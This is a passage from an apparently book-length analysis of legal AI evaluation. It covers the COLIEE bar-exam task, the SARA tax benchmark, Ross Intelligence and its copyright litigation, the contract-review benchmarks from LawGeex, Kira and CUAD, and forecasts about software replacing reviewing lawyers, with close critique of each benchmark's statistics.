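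Part of the reason may be the way legislation is written. Correa, Buscaldi and Rosso (2009) hypothesized that answers are usually worded much like the questions, so their entry looked for paragraphs that shared sequences of words with the question. This method suits a directive that defines a term once and then repeats it, and a test whose question writers can see the answering paragraph and borrow its vocabulary. Members of the public with a legal problem have no such paragraph in front of them, so scores from tests like this probably overstate how well word matching would work for them.

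### COLIEE and the Japanese bar exam

Finding the right paragraph does not settle a legal question if somebody still has to apply it. The Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE), held since 2014, tests both parts of the job. It takes true-or-false statements from the Japanese bar exam and offers them in Japanese and in English translation. Later rounds added tasks on Canadian court decisions. For each Japanese statement, a program must do two things:

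- find the articles of the Civil Code that bear on it;
- decide whether those articles entail the statement, meaning that it must be true if they are.

In one of the competition's sample items, a person pushes somebody out of the path of a car and dirties that person's expensive kimono. The statement is that the rescuer does not have to pay for the kimono. This is true under Article 698, which covers people who look after another person's affairs without being asked. If they act to save that person from imminent danger to body, reputation or property, they are liable for the resulting damage only if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

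The statement is hard for a search program to match to Article 698, which does not mention cars, pushing or clothes. The two share words about damage and compensation, but many of the code's thousand or so articles also use those words, including those on accidents and broken contracts. The program has to connect the oncoming car with "imminent danger" and the push with looking after someone's affairs.

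Even with the right article, a program can't get the answer by matching words. A statement that the rescuer does have to pay would use nearly all the same words, but it would be false. The program also has to handle the exception for bad faith or gross negligence. Nothing in the facts suggests either, so the general rule applies, but one added sentence about a reckless rescuer could reverse the result.

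COLIEE scores the search for articles by F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

With 50% precision and 80% recall, F1 is 62% and F2 is 71%. F2's greater weight on recall suits lawyers, who usually mind a missed article more than an unnecessary one. The competition scores true-or-false answers by plain accuracy, which is much more informative here than in document review. True and false statements are about equally common, so a program that always gives the same answer scores only about 50%.

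In the early rounds, teams relied on shared words, grammatical analysis and hand-written rules for negation and exceptions, and the best entry usually got between 60% and 70% of the statements right. The 2020 winner, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text, got 81 of 112 right (72%). The 2021 winner combined several BERT models and got 57 of 81 right (70%). By 2024 teams were using large language models, and the best entry got 90 of 109 right (83%). Those models are several generations behind the ones available in late 2026, so current systems may score higher.

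### What a small test can show

The bar exam supplies only a limited number of suitable statements each year, which makes COLIEE's scores imprecise. Suppose a program gets 42 of 70 statements right, or 60%. The formula behind the sample in Da Silva Moore gives the margin:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 70) = 0.115

The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the program's true accuracy could be between about 49% and 71%. Guessing by coin flip would get at least 42 statements right about 6% of the time. To cut the margin to two points, the organisers would need about 2,300 statements, which would take decades of exams to collect.

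Picking the best of many entries adds to the problem. If twenty programs each guessed at random on 70 statements, the best of them would score about 61% on average, so a winning score of 60% would be no evidence that the program did better than guessing. The score would mean more if the same team repeated it the following year on new statements.

Comparisons between years need the same caution. The winning scores in 2020 and 2024 differ by ten points, but the margin of error on that difference is about eleven points, and some exams are harder than others. Improvement is still the most likely explanation, given how much language models improved on other tests in those years. An important advantage of COLIEE over a fixed benchmark is that it uses new statements every year, so a program is less likely to have been trained on text that contains them and their answers.

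### SARA: a logic program against BERT

The Évora system failed mainly because it could not turn enough text into correct facts. SARA, a test that Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme published in 2020, shows how much difference that step makes. It uses nine sections of the US federal tax code and a few hundred short invented cases. For some cases a program must decide whether a statement about the law is true, and for others it must calculate how much tax somebody owes.

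The three researchers translated the nine sections by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logic that the Évora researchers had also used. Tax law treats people as unmarried if a court has legally separated them from their spouse. In simplified form, the rule becomes:

unmarried(Person, Year) if legally_separated(Person, Date) and Date is not after the end of Year

Suppose a court separated Alice from her husband in May 2016, and the question is whether she counts as married for 2017. The program finds the separation among the facts, checks that May 2016 is before the end of 2017, and classifies her as unmarried. Another rule can then use this result to choose her tax rate, and a third can calculate her tax. The program passes on each result exactly, however many rules are involved.

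The Prolog program answered every case correctly. BERT did little better than guessing on the true-or-false cases, even after further pretraining on legal text. But people had translated both the statutes and the facts of every case into Prolog, while BERT had to work from the English. The perfect score shows that the cases have definite answers, which logic can reach once somebody has done the translation. The test did not cover whether a logic program could read a tax return and a statute by itself, which the Évora system had attempted with court decisions.

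BERT's failure is still informative because the nine sections contain all the rules and the cases need little background knowledge. To apply the rules, a program has to follow cross-references, compare dates and do arithmetic, and training on a few hundred examples did not teach BERT to do this.

In 2023 the same researchers reported that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, got 71% of the true-or-false cases right, compared with 59% for the best earlier system. The tax code was probably in GPT-3's training text, so they also tested it on artificial statutes full of invented terms, which it could not have seen before. It did badly on simple questions about these statutes, so some of its success on SARA may have come from having memorized the tax code rather than from applying the text it was given. OpenAI adapted a SARA case for its public demonstration of GPT-4 in March 2023,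 and the three researchers later showed that the model's answer was wrong.

These results are old, and current models are far better at multi-step reasoning. Their training data is also more likely to include SARA, whose cases and answers have been public since 2020. A high score on SARA today would need to be confirmed on new cases or invented statutes.

### Ross Intelligence and its training memos

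While researchers were running these small tests, a start-up called Ross Intelligence was selling legal question answering to law firms. The best account of how its product worked comes from the lawsuit over its training data. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had entered a competition to apply Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, to a problem in an industry of their choice. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, they wanted to answer legal research questions without keyword searches, and they founded the company to develop the idea.

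Ross's program took a question in plain language and returned passages from a collection of about ten million American court opinions. It did not write its own text, so it could not make up a case, though it could return an irrelevant one. Magesh (2025), in *Hallucination‐Free*, found made-up cases in newer legal research tools.

To learn which passages answer which questions, the program needed labelled examples. The obvious source was Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of each point of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it came from, so the pairs closely resemble questions and answers. Cline Williams' *New Ruling on AI and Copyright Infringement Provides Insight into Courts' View* (2025) notes that Ross first asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused to give one to a competitor.

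Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The writers labelled each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant, depending on how fully it answered the question, and each memo needed at least one passage with each label. The memos therefore gave Ross between 100,000 and 150,000 labelled examples.

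The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, described in one case document as an easy way to frame them. For example, a headnote stating that bankruptcy does not cancel a debt obtained by fraud could become "Does bankruptcy cancel a debt obtained by fraud?" The writer could then label the passage linked to the headnote "great", a passage about cancelling debts in general "topical", and one about filing deadlines "irrelevant". Montgomery-Reeves records that the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Westlaw's editors had therefore supplied the wording of these questions and much of the judgement about what counted as a good answer.

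Document review software also learns from labelled examples, but a party to a lawsuit labels its own documents for its own case. Ross needed labels covering American law in general, and creating them from scratch would have meant paying lawyers to read a very large number of opinions.

### The sponsored benchmark

Ross advertised its product as a rival to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched. Ross also commissioned a study, according to LawNext (2017). That study, Blue Hill Research's *ROSS Intelligence & Artificial Intelligence in Legal Research* (2017), reported that Ross found 42.9% more relevant authorities than older search tools and cut research time by 22% to 30%.

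Blue Hill randomly divided sixteen experienced legal researchers into four groups of four and gave them seven questions about American bankruptcy law, with up to two hours for each. None had used their assigned tools before, and they knew relatively little about bankruptcy. One group used keyword search on Westlaw or its competitor LexisNexis, and another used those services' natural-language search, which accepts ordinary sentences. The other two groups used Ross as well as one of these two kinds of search.

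Blue Hill then examined the first 20 results of every query. It measured what share of all the relevant cases appeared there, what share of the results were relevant, and how well each tool ranked them. It scored the ranking with NDCG, a standard measure that gives a relevant result less credit the further down the list it appears. A relevant result in place i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1), and the score is the total of these credits divided by the total for a perfect ranking. If only two cases are relevant, the score is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.92 when they come first and third, and 0.32 when they come tenth and twentieth.

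| | Keyword search | Natural-language search | Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant cases found | about 31% | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Share of results that were relevant | 25.8% | about 33% | 37.9% |
| Ranking score (NDCG) | about 0.27 | about 0.42 | 0.61 |

The approximate figures follow from the percentage improvements in the report. Ross found about 79% more relevant cases than keyword search but only 6.5% more than natural-language search, and the advertised 42.9% is the average of the two. A firm that already used natural-language search would have gained 3.4 percentage points. Ross's advantage over natural-language search was much larger in ranking, at 46%.

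That advantage is hard to interpret because of how Blue Hill Research defined relevance. A case counted as relevant if any participant cited it in an answer, and each further citation gave it more weight. Half of the participants were using Ross. People tend to read and cite what appears near the top of a list, so a case that Ross ranked highly was more likely to be counted as relevant, which then raised Ross's score. Natural-language and keyword search benefited from the same effect, but each had fewer people using it without Ross and citing the results. Blue Hill called its method conservative because it could miss relevant cases that nobody cited. Missing those cases would lower the measured performance of every tool, but it would not remove the bias between them. Independent lawyers could have avoided the problem by judging the cases without knowing which tool had found them, as the assessors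 did at TREC.

The time savings come from comparing people who had two tools with people who had one. The groups with Ross spent about 37 minutes researching each question, compared with roughly 52 minutes for keyword search and 47 for natural-language search. David Houlihan, who wrote the report, told LawNext that Blue Hill had planned a group using Ross alone but cut it before the study began. Each group also had only four people, so one person who took 20 minutes less per question than the others would lower the group's average by five minutes.

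Blue Hill estimated a financial return of 176% to 545%, based on these time savings and the assumption that lawyers would turn a quarter of their unbillable research time into billable work. The report drew no conclusion about whether Ross improved legal analysis or the written answers, which clients would care about most.

The researchers' confidence resembles that of the STAIRS lawyers. They rated how confident they were that their tools had returned every case needed for a complete answer. The two groups with Ross averaged 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5, while the groups without it averaged 3.3 and 3.5. Yet Ross's first 20 results contained only 55.8% of the cases that Blue Hill counted as relevant. The comparison is imperfect because a complete answer may not need every case that somebody cited, and the groups with Ross also had a second tool.

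### The copyright case

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The case continued even though Ross no longer offered a product. By the time of the appeal, Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for their actions. The parties still disputed whether copyright protected the headnotes and whether Ross's copying was fair use, which American law permits without a licence.

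Judge Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge hearing the case as a trial judge in Delaware, changed his mind on both. In 2023 he largely refused to decide the case without a jury. Crouch (2025) recounts that he reconsidered while preparing for a trial scheduled for August 2024, and in February 2025 ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. He started with 2,830 headnotes that, according to Ross's own expert, closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the court opinions. He then compared the texts himself and kept the headnotes for which he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

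The comparison with the opinions mattered because copyright does not cover judges' opinions. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language and try to keep each headnote under 800 characters, so Ross could argue that headnotes contain little that is original. Bibas considered choosing and condensing a point of law creative enough for copyright to apply.

Courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the market. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rejects Fair-Use Defense in Westlaw AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Bibas decided for Thomson Reuters because of the purpose and the market harm. Ross had used the headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters had also used them to train its own AI search tool. The other two factors favoured Ross, whose customers saw only passages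 from public opinions and never the headnotes.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes had a creative spark and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose to compete directly. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argued that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. His objection has some force for a headnote that states a simple rule in one sentence, because an accurate summary has to stay close to the rule. It is weaker where the editor had to choose among several facts and points, and Bibas had already excluded hundreds of headnotes from his ruling.

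The decision may matter to companies that train large language models, but Ross's program was a search engine. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this difference, although copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. A developer whose product does not compete with the works used to train it could argue that the market harm is different.

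Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that Ross's lawyers plan to petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of the cases it receives.

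## Contract review software: clause extraction, the LawGeex contest and CUAD

A company that buys another also takes on its contracts. Before the sale, the buyer's lawyers read those contracts for terms that could lower the value of the business or create new liabilities, a process called due diligence. Junior lawyers usually do this work. They search for a list of standard clauses and copy what they find into a spreadsheet, as Roegiest, Hudek and McNulty describe in *A Dataset and an Examination of Identifying Passages for Due Diligence* (2018). All three worked for Kira Systems, a Toronto company that sold software for this task.

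One real clause in their article lets either party, on written notice, "terminate this Agreement upon the Merger or Bankruptcy of the other party". This is a change-of-control clause, which gives a party certain rights if the other gets a new owner. If the target's largest customer has such a clause in its contract, it might leave as soon as the sale goes through. The capital M suggests that the contract defines "Merger" elsewhere, and the buyer's lawyer needs that definition to know whether buying the company's shares would count as a merger.

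The buyer's lawyer needs to find the relevant sentence and its exact terms, whereas a lawyer in discovery can hand over a responsive document without identifying the sentence that makes it responsive. Courts accept a reasonable discovery search that misses some documents, but a buyer that misses one important clause bears the loss itself. Sometimes it is useful to learn that a clause is absent, for example that no customer has a right to the lowest price the company offers anyone. Time is often so short that the lawyers read only a small sample of the contracts and use it to estimate the risk of the rest.

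Contract review software is also easier to reuse. A discovery classifier is usually of no further use once the case ends, but a program that recognises change-of-control clauses can work on the next purchase as well, so a vendor can afford to label hundreds of examples of each clause.

### From patterns to labelled sequences

The simplest extraction program uses patterns written by hand, such as "change" within three words of "control". That pattern misses the merger clause, which contains neither word, and wrongly selects a passage about a "Change Control request", a procedure for approving changes to a product. Adding "terminate" near "merger" would catch the clause but still miss another of Kira's examples, in which a borrower promises not to "cease to be a wholly-owned Subsidiary" of its parent. Each new pattern also brings new false hits, so the list gets longer and harder to maintain.

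*A Deep Learning Approach to Contract Element Extraction* (Chalkidis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) treated the task as sequence labelling, in which a program decides whether each word belongs to the wanted item. For the merger clause, the program would label every word from "Either" to the final "party" as inside the clause and the surrounding words as outside it. The paper used about 3,500 contracts with labels for 11 kinds of element, mostly shorter than this clause, including parties, dates and governing law.

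Their earlier programs had classified each word from a fixed window of words around it. The new one was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a passage word by word in both directions, so that a distant word can affect the result. The window programs had an average F1 of 69%, which rose to 86% when hand-written rules corrected their output. The best network reached 88% without any rules. The main gain was not having to maintain rules fitted to each program's errors. The window programs with rules still did better on contract values (82% against 74%), one of the three elements with the fewest training examples.

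BERT did not immediately improve on this. In *Neural Contract Element Extraction Revisited* (2021), Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues found that the LSTM had an average F1 of 95% on contract headers, against 92% for BERT, and led by four to five points on leases and governing-law sections. They attributed the difference to word order. In "signed on February 26th, 2021, and effective as of May 1st", only the order of the words shows which is the signing date and which is the effective date. Putting an LSTM on top of a BERT model pretrained on legal text closed the gap on headers and leases.

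### Kira's sentence labels

Labelling single words works well for a date but less well for a clause of several sentences. Kira labelled whole sentences instead, using a conditional random field, a statistical method that chooses the labels of neighbouring sentences together.

Suppose the merger clause continues with a sentence requiring notice by courier and another about refunding fees after a merger. A classifier gives the three sentences scores of 3, −0.5 and 2, where a positive score means "probably part of the clause". If it judges each one separately, it selects the first and third and leaves a hole in the middle. A conditional random field also adds, say, 1 point for each pair of neighbours with the same label and subtracts 1 for each pair with different labels:

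- Select all three: 3 − 0.5 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6.5
- Select the first and third: 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3

It therefore selects the whole clause. In practice the program learns the size of these bonuses and penalties from labelled contracts.

Roegiest and colleagues tested the method on 50 kinds of clause in more than 4,000 documents with about 15 million sentences. Even for the most common kind, fewer than 1% of the sentences were relevant. The table compares the method with logistic regression, which judged each sentence separately.

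| | Conditional random field | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant sentences found | 85% | 65% |
| Share of relevant passages found, at least in part | 94% | 88% |
| Precision, by passage | 92% | 79% |
| Passages found only in part | 13% | 40% |
| Passages found in pieces, with gaps | 2% | 24% |

The passage scores are generous because any overlap with the lawyers' label counts as a success. A program that marked every sentence in a contract would score nearly 100% on both recall and precision. Some leniency about boundaries is reasonable, though. In Roegiest and McNulty's *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, nine lawyers reviewed 50 contracts for five topics and agreed fairly well on where the relevant text was, but less on where it began and ended.

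Kira tested its own product on labels its staff had refined with the software's help. After each round of training, annotators reviewed the program's errors and revised their labels, and in extreme cases removed documents that distorted the results. This is a sensible way to build a product, but it probably makes the scores higher than they would be on unfamiliar contracts. Most of the documents were American and Canadian credit agreements. Kira considered its training data for change-of-control clauses an important competitive advantage and withheld it, so the published scores do not cover the clause that buyers may care about most.

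Some details, such as the start date of a lease, are shorter than a sentence. To extract these, Donnelly and Roegiest (*The Utility of Context When Extracting Entities From Legal Documents*) found it better to first identify the sentences likely to contain them, then label words only within those sentences.

### Marking the start and end of an answer

Later neural models treat extraction as a reading test. The program asks a question about the contract and marks the passage that answers it:

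1. It divides the contract into overlapping windows of a few hundred words.
2. It joins each window to a question, such as which parts concern a change of control.
3. The network gives each word one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end.
4. The program adds the two scores for each possible passage. If "Either" scores 4.1 as a start and the final "party" scores 3.6 as an end, the merger clause gets 7.7.
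5. It subtracts the score for "no answer here". If that is 2.5, the result is 5.2.
6. It returns the passage if the result is above a cut-off.

The last two steps matter because most windows contain no change-of-control clause, and a program that always returned its best guess would produce a passage from every window.

### The LawGeex contest

In February 2018, LawGeex, an Israeli company that sold contract review software, announced that artificial intelligence had "overtaken lawyers for the first time" at spotting risks in everyday contracts. The press release, *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), reported average accuracy of 94% for the software and 85% for 20 experienced American lawyers.

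The contest used five non-disclosure agreements, in which companies promise to keep each other's information confidential. According to Superlegal, a sister brand of LawGeex, the agreements came from the Enron data, and the software had never processed them. Law professors and experienced lawyers drew up a list of 30 issues that might appear in such an agreement. The human contestants had four hours to mark where each issue appeared, using a drop-down menu. The organisers told them to set aside what they knew and follow the definitions supplied.

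Christopher Ray, a consultant, marked the results. Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) explains that "accuracy" here meant F1. The scores therefore do not show how many issues each side missed.

The lawyers' scores also varied widely around their average. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that two averaged 95%, slightly above the software. Others scored as low as 55% and 58% on a single agreement. The lawyers took 92 minutes on average and the software took 26 seconds, not counting the time needed to train it and check its answers.

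LawGeex had trained the software on tens of thousands of contracts. The Law Gazette says these were non-disclosure agreements, while Superlegal describes training on more than a dozen contract types. Either way, the software was trained on far more examples than most lawyers will ever see of a kind of contract that repeats the same issues. The instruction to follow the supplied definitions may also have helped the software if those definitions resembled categories it had already learned, since the lawyers had to put aside their own habits.

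Five documents are also too few to show how well the software would do on another. If it had scored 60% on a sixth agreement with unusual wording, its average would have fallen from 94% to 88%. The sample of 20 lawyers gives a better idea of how much lawyers vary, but they all reviewed the same five agreements.

Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, raised a different objection in *Automated Review of Contracts* (Adams on Contract Drafting). He thought the issues were too broad to be of much use. One was whether the agreement restricted poaching staff, but a lawyer also needs to know whether it bans hiring them or only approaching them. Similarly, flagging the merger clause as "change of control: yes" would not tell the buyer who may terminate or what counts as a merger. Adams, who heads a division of the rival company LegalSifter, also complained that the lawyers had no checklist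 and relied on experience. He seems to have been mistaken, since they had the list of 30 issues and the definitions.

LawGeex itself said that the software could not work as a "standalone tool". The contest supports only the claim that the software matched a set of supplied definitions better than most of the lawyers did on five routine agreements, which is narrower than the claim in its announcement.

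### CUAD and precision at 80% recall

Three years later, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published *CUAD*, a much larger test that anyone could repeat. They worked with the Atticus Project, a nonprofit group of legal experts, to label 510 contracts of 25 types. The contracts came from EDGAR, the database where American public companies file important agreements, and they are longer and more heavily negotiated than most. The labels mark 13,101 clauses in 41 categories, from governing law to limits on liability.

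After 70 to 100 hours of training, law students did the first labelling using more than 100 pages of rules. Three more people checked each label. The team also ran eBrevia, a commercial extraction program, and added any correct clauses it found that the students had missed.

CUAD defines a change-of-control clause as one that lets a party terminate the contract, or requires that the party be notified or give its consent, if the other party merges, sells most of its assets or otherwise changes hands. The merger clause fits this definition. On average, the text for each category makes up about 0.25% of a contract.

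The evaluators count a program's passage as correct if the number of different words it shares with the label is at least half the number of different words in the two combined. The full merger clause has 17 different words. If a program returns it from "may terminate" onwards, the passage has 12 of them, and it is a match because 12 / 17 = 0.71. If the program returns only "upon the Merger or Bankruptcy of the other party", the passage has 8, and 8 / 17 = 0.47, so the evaluators count both a missed clause and a false alarm, although the passage would have led a lawyer to the right place.

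Hendrycks and colleagues trained ten models on 80% of the contracts and tested them on the other 20%. One of their main measures was precision at 80% recall, which is the share of a model's selections that were correct when its cut-off was low enough to find 80% of the labelled clauses. The last column shows roughly how many passages a lawyer would have to read to find 80 of 100 clauses.

| Model | Precision at 80% recall | Passages to read |
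|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard size | 8.2% | 976 |
| RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining | 31.1% | 257 |
| DeBERTa, a newer and larger relative | 44.0% | 182 |

DeBERTa was the best of the ten models by this measure. Its precision fell to 17.8% at 90% recall, so finding ten more clauses would mean reading about 506 passages instead of 182. The other nine models scored zero at 90% recall. Reading 182 passages is much quicker than reading 100 pages of contract, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought 80% recall might already be enough for some lawyers, although a buyer who relied on it would miss one clause in five.

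DeBERTa's area under the precision-recall curve was close to 100% for some clause types but only about 20% for others. This measure summarises precision at every cut-off, and a perfect model scores 100%.

Training RoBERTa on ten times as many labelled contracts raised its score on the same measure from 27.6% to 42.6%. That gain was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the ten models. Pretraining on eight gigabytes of unlabelled contracts added less than three points.

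### Choosing the cut-off in advance

Precision at 80% recall is measured at a cut-off chosen using the test answers, but a law firm has to choose its cut-off before it knows the answers. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested cut-offs chosen without the test answers, using a public RoBERTa model already trained on CUAD. He set a cut-off for each clause type on 62 of the training contracts, aiming for 90% recall, and applied these cut-offs to the 102 test contracts.

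Recall was 82.2% and precision 8.2%. The model found 2,172 of the 2,643 labelled passages but returned 30,464, or about 300 per contract. Many of these were overlapping versions of the same text, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021. When Tekin counted every returned passage that matched a label as correct, including duplicates, precision was 20.3%.

Most of the model's answers were to questions about clauses that the contract did not contain. The test included 2,938 such questions, and the model still returned text for 1,335 of them (45.4%). It gave a false answer for all 95 contracts that had no clause against disparaging the other party. Such a program is of little help to a buyer who wants to confirm that a clause is absent.

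The test also has few examples of many clause types. Only nine of the 41 types appear in at least 30 test contracts and are absent from at least 30. Just one test contract provides for source code escrow, in which a software company deposits its code with a third party. Tekin's program had no example from which to set a cut-off for this type, so it returned nothing and missed all five relevant passages. It also made no false alarms on the other 101 contracts, so its results would look perfect if only those were checked.

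### How 94% and 44% fit together

The LawGeex and CUAD figures measure different things. DeBERTa's F1 was 57% at 80% recall and 44% precision. That F1 is the number to compare with LawGeex's 94%, and it is still 37 points lower.

The documents explain part of the difference between the LawGeex and CUAD results. LawGeex tested one kind of short, repetitive agreement, while CUAD has 25 kinds, some over 100 pages long. Training data probably explains more. LawGeex trained on tens of thousands of contracts and CUAD's models on 408, and performance in the CUAD experiments depended strongly on labels. Kira's passage-level F1 of 93% fits this explanation, since Kira had an average of about 200 documents with an example of each clause and tested mainly on credit agreements. Kira's scoring was also easier, because it counted any overlap with the label as correct.

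Searching for rare clauses also creates more chances for false alarms. A standard non-disclosure agreement probably contains many of the 30 issues, so few are left to flag wrongly. About 70% of the questions in CUAD's test have no answer, and software can return irrelevant text for any of them.

The CUAD experiments did not test lawyers, so they cannot show whether the models were worse than lawyers. The labels went through several rounds of checking, and a single lawyer reading the same contracts under time pressure would not have matched them perfectly. The models' low scores show that success on routine agreements did not yet extend to complicated ones when training data was limited.

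### Newer models on the same contracts

Researchers have since tested large language models on CUAD, but often with a different task or scoring rule. These models usually return text without a reliable confidence score, so researchers have no cut-off to adjust until recall reaches 80%. This makes it difficult to compare a current model with DeBERTa's 44%.

*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) accepts a passage if the word overlap is above 0.15 instead of 0.5. Under that rule, the three words "Merger or Bankruptcy" would count as finding the whole merger clause (3 / 17 = 0.18). *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) covers only eight categories, mostly simple ones such as parties and dates. In *MExAS* (2026), AI agents receive clauses already cut out of the contracts and must find all those of one type, about 5% of the collection.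 None of these tests requires a program to find a rare clause in a full contract and mark where it starts and ends, as CUAD originally did.

*ContractEval* (2025) stays closer to the original CUAD test, using the same 102 contracts. Commercial models generally did better than open ones, which more often returned no relevant clause when the contract contained one. This error is the opposite of the one Tekin found, and more dangerous for a buyer.

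A model that writes its answer can also change the terms. It might report that a party "must" terminate after a merger, or omit the requirement for written notice. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models on CUAD, lists such changes as the main risk for 27 of the 41 clause types. The older models could mark the wrong passage but could not alter its wording. A simple safeguard is to check that any quoted text appears word for word in the contract.

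Inconsistencies in some of CUAD's labels limit how much a high score would mean. *LexGLUE* (2021), a set of legal language tests, leaves CUAD out partly for this reason. In the category for parties, for instance, some labels give only a company's name and others give a whole phrase defining how the contract refers to it, so a program can lose points for choosing the wrong style.

As with the SARA tax cases, the models' training data may also have included the answers, because CUAD's labels have been public since 2021 and its contracts for longer. Tekin could not establish which contracts even the small model in his test had been trained on, and developers of large models seldom publish enough detail for anyone to check. A test that avoids this problem would need newly labeled contracts filed after the model's training ended. Hendrycks and colleagues valued the work of labeling CUAD at more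 than $2 million, which probably explains why researchers keep reusing the labels.

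## The forecast that software would replace reviewing lawyers

### The 2011 headline

In March 2011, almost a year before the Da Silva Moore ruling, the *New York Times* published John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) quotes its main comparison. In 1978, five television studios involved in an antitrust case against CBS examined six million documents for more than $2.2 million. In January 2011, the Californian company Blackstone Discovery helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000.

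The studios paid about 37 cents per document in 1978, or roughly $1.25 in 2011 money, while Blackstone charged less than 7 cents in 2011. Markoff wrote only that Blackstone had "helped analyze" the documents, so lawyers may have charged separately for reading what its software found. But the studios' price was very low by later standards. Verizon's review cost about $8.50 per document, so comparing Blackstone with Verizon would have shown a much larger saving.

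The most dramatic forecast about jobs came from Mike Lynch, the founder of Autonomy, which sold such software. *The need for e-discovery tools*, a practitioner's commentary on Markoff's article, repeats Lynch's estimate that one lawyer would be able to do the work of 500. Markoff also quoted the economist David Autor, who saw no reason to think that technology creates unemployment but doubted that it always leads to better jobs.

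Some readers thought Markoff had blamed the wrong cause. In *Robots Versus Aliens*, the law professor Dorf (2011) pointed out that these lawyers were already losing their jobs because clients wanted lower bills and law firms had outsourced much of the reading. Language Log put most of the blame on the recession, and then on law schools for recruiting too many students.

### JPMorgan's 360,000 hours

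A second widely repeated figure appeared in February 2017, when Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan software did in seconds what had taken lawyers 360,000 hours. The bank supplied the number. In *Redefining the Financial Services Industry*, a letter reviewing 2016, its chief operating officer wrote that a program called COiN could extract 150 details from each of the 12,000 commercial credit agreements the bank handled a year, and that manual review took "as many as 360,000 hours per year".

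The 360,000 hours come to 30 hours per agreement, or 12 minutes for each detail, and equal a year's work for about 180 people at 2,000 hours each. The letter does not show how the bank calculated the figure, how accurate the program was, or how long employees spent checking its output. Bloomberg's headline left out "as many as" and mentioned only lawyers. According to ABA Journal's *JPMorgan Chase uses tech to save 360,000 hours of annual work*, both lawyers and loan officers had worked the hours.

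Even if the bank calculated the figure correctly, it is poor evidence about discovery, because COiN looked for the same details in one kind of contract every year.

### Where the money went

The nonprofit research organisation RAND published better evidence on the cost of discovery in *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras. They persuaded eight very large companies to share their spending records in confidence. Each company chose at least five cases, which yielded usable data for 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. Pace and Zakaras warned that neither the companies nor the cases were a representative sample.

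In a typical case, review accounted for 73% of spending, processing the files for 19% and collecting them for 8%. Outside law firms received about 70% of all spending. Pace and Zakaras wanted to cut review costs by three quarters, a target they admitted was arbitrary. That would bring review costs down to about the level of processing costs and reduce total spending by 55% (0.73 × 0.75).

They doubted that cheaper or faster readers could achieve this. Pay for temporary lawyers in the United States had probably reached its lowest point, and sending documents to India or the Philippines raised problems of security, supervision and privilege. The highest claimed reading speed, 100 documents an hour, allows 36 seconds per document. In that time a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words and understand half of them.

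RAND therefore recommended predictive coding for large cases, and urged "public-spirited litigants" to use it openly so that judges could rule on it. But RAND had little evidence that it would save enough money. It relied on a study by Equivio, a company that sold such software. The study estimated that the software would cut lawyers' hours by about 80%, but left out the vendor's fees.

### How Remus and Levy reached 13%

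Work that accounts for a large share of discovery spending does not necessarily take up a large share of lawyers' time. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) estimated how software would affect lawyers' working time, using invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. The invoices for 2014 totaled $2.31 billion. Remus, a law professor, and Levy, an economist, sorted the billing codes into 13 kinds of task and judged how far existing software could automate each.

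The table shows the effect on firms with more than 1,000 lawyers if software removed 85% of the hours spent on document review, 19% of the hours spent on partly automatable tasks, and 5% of all other hours.

| Task | Share of billed hours | Assumed reduction | Hours saved, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review in discovery | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 19% | 5.4% |
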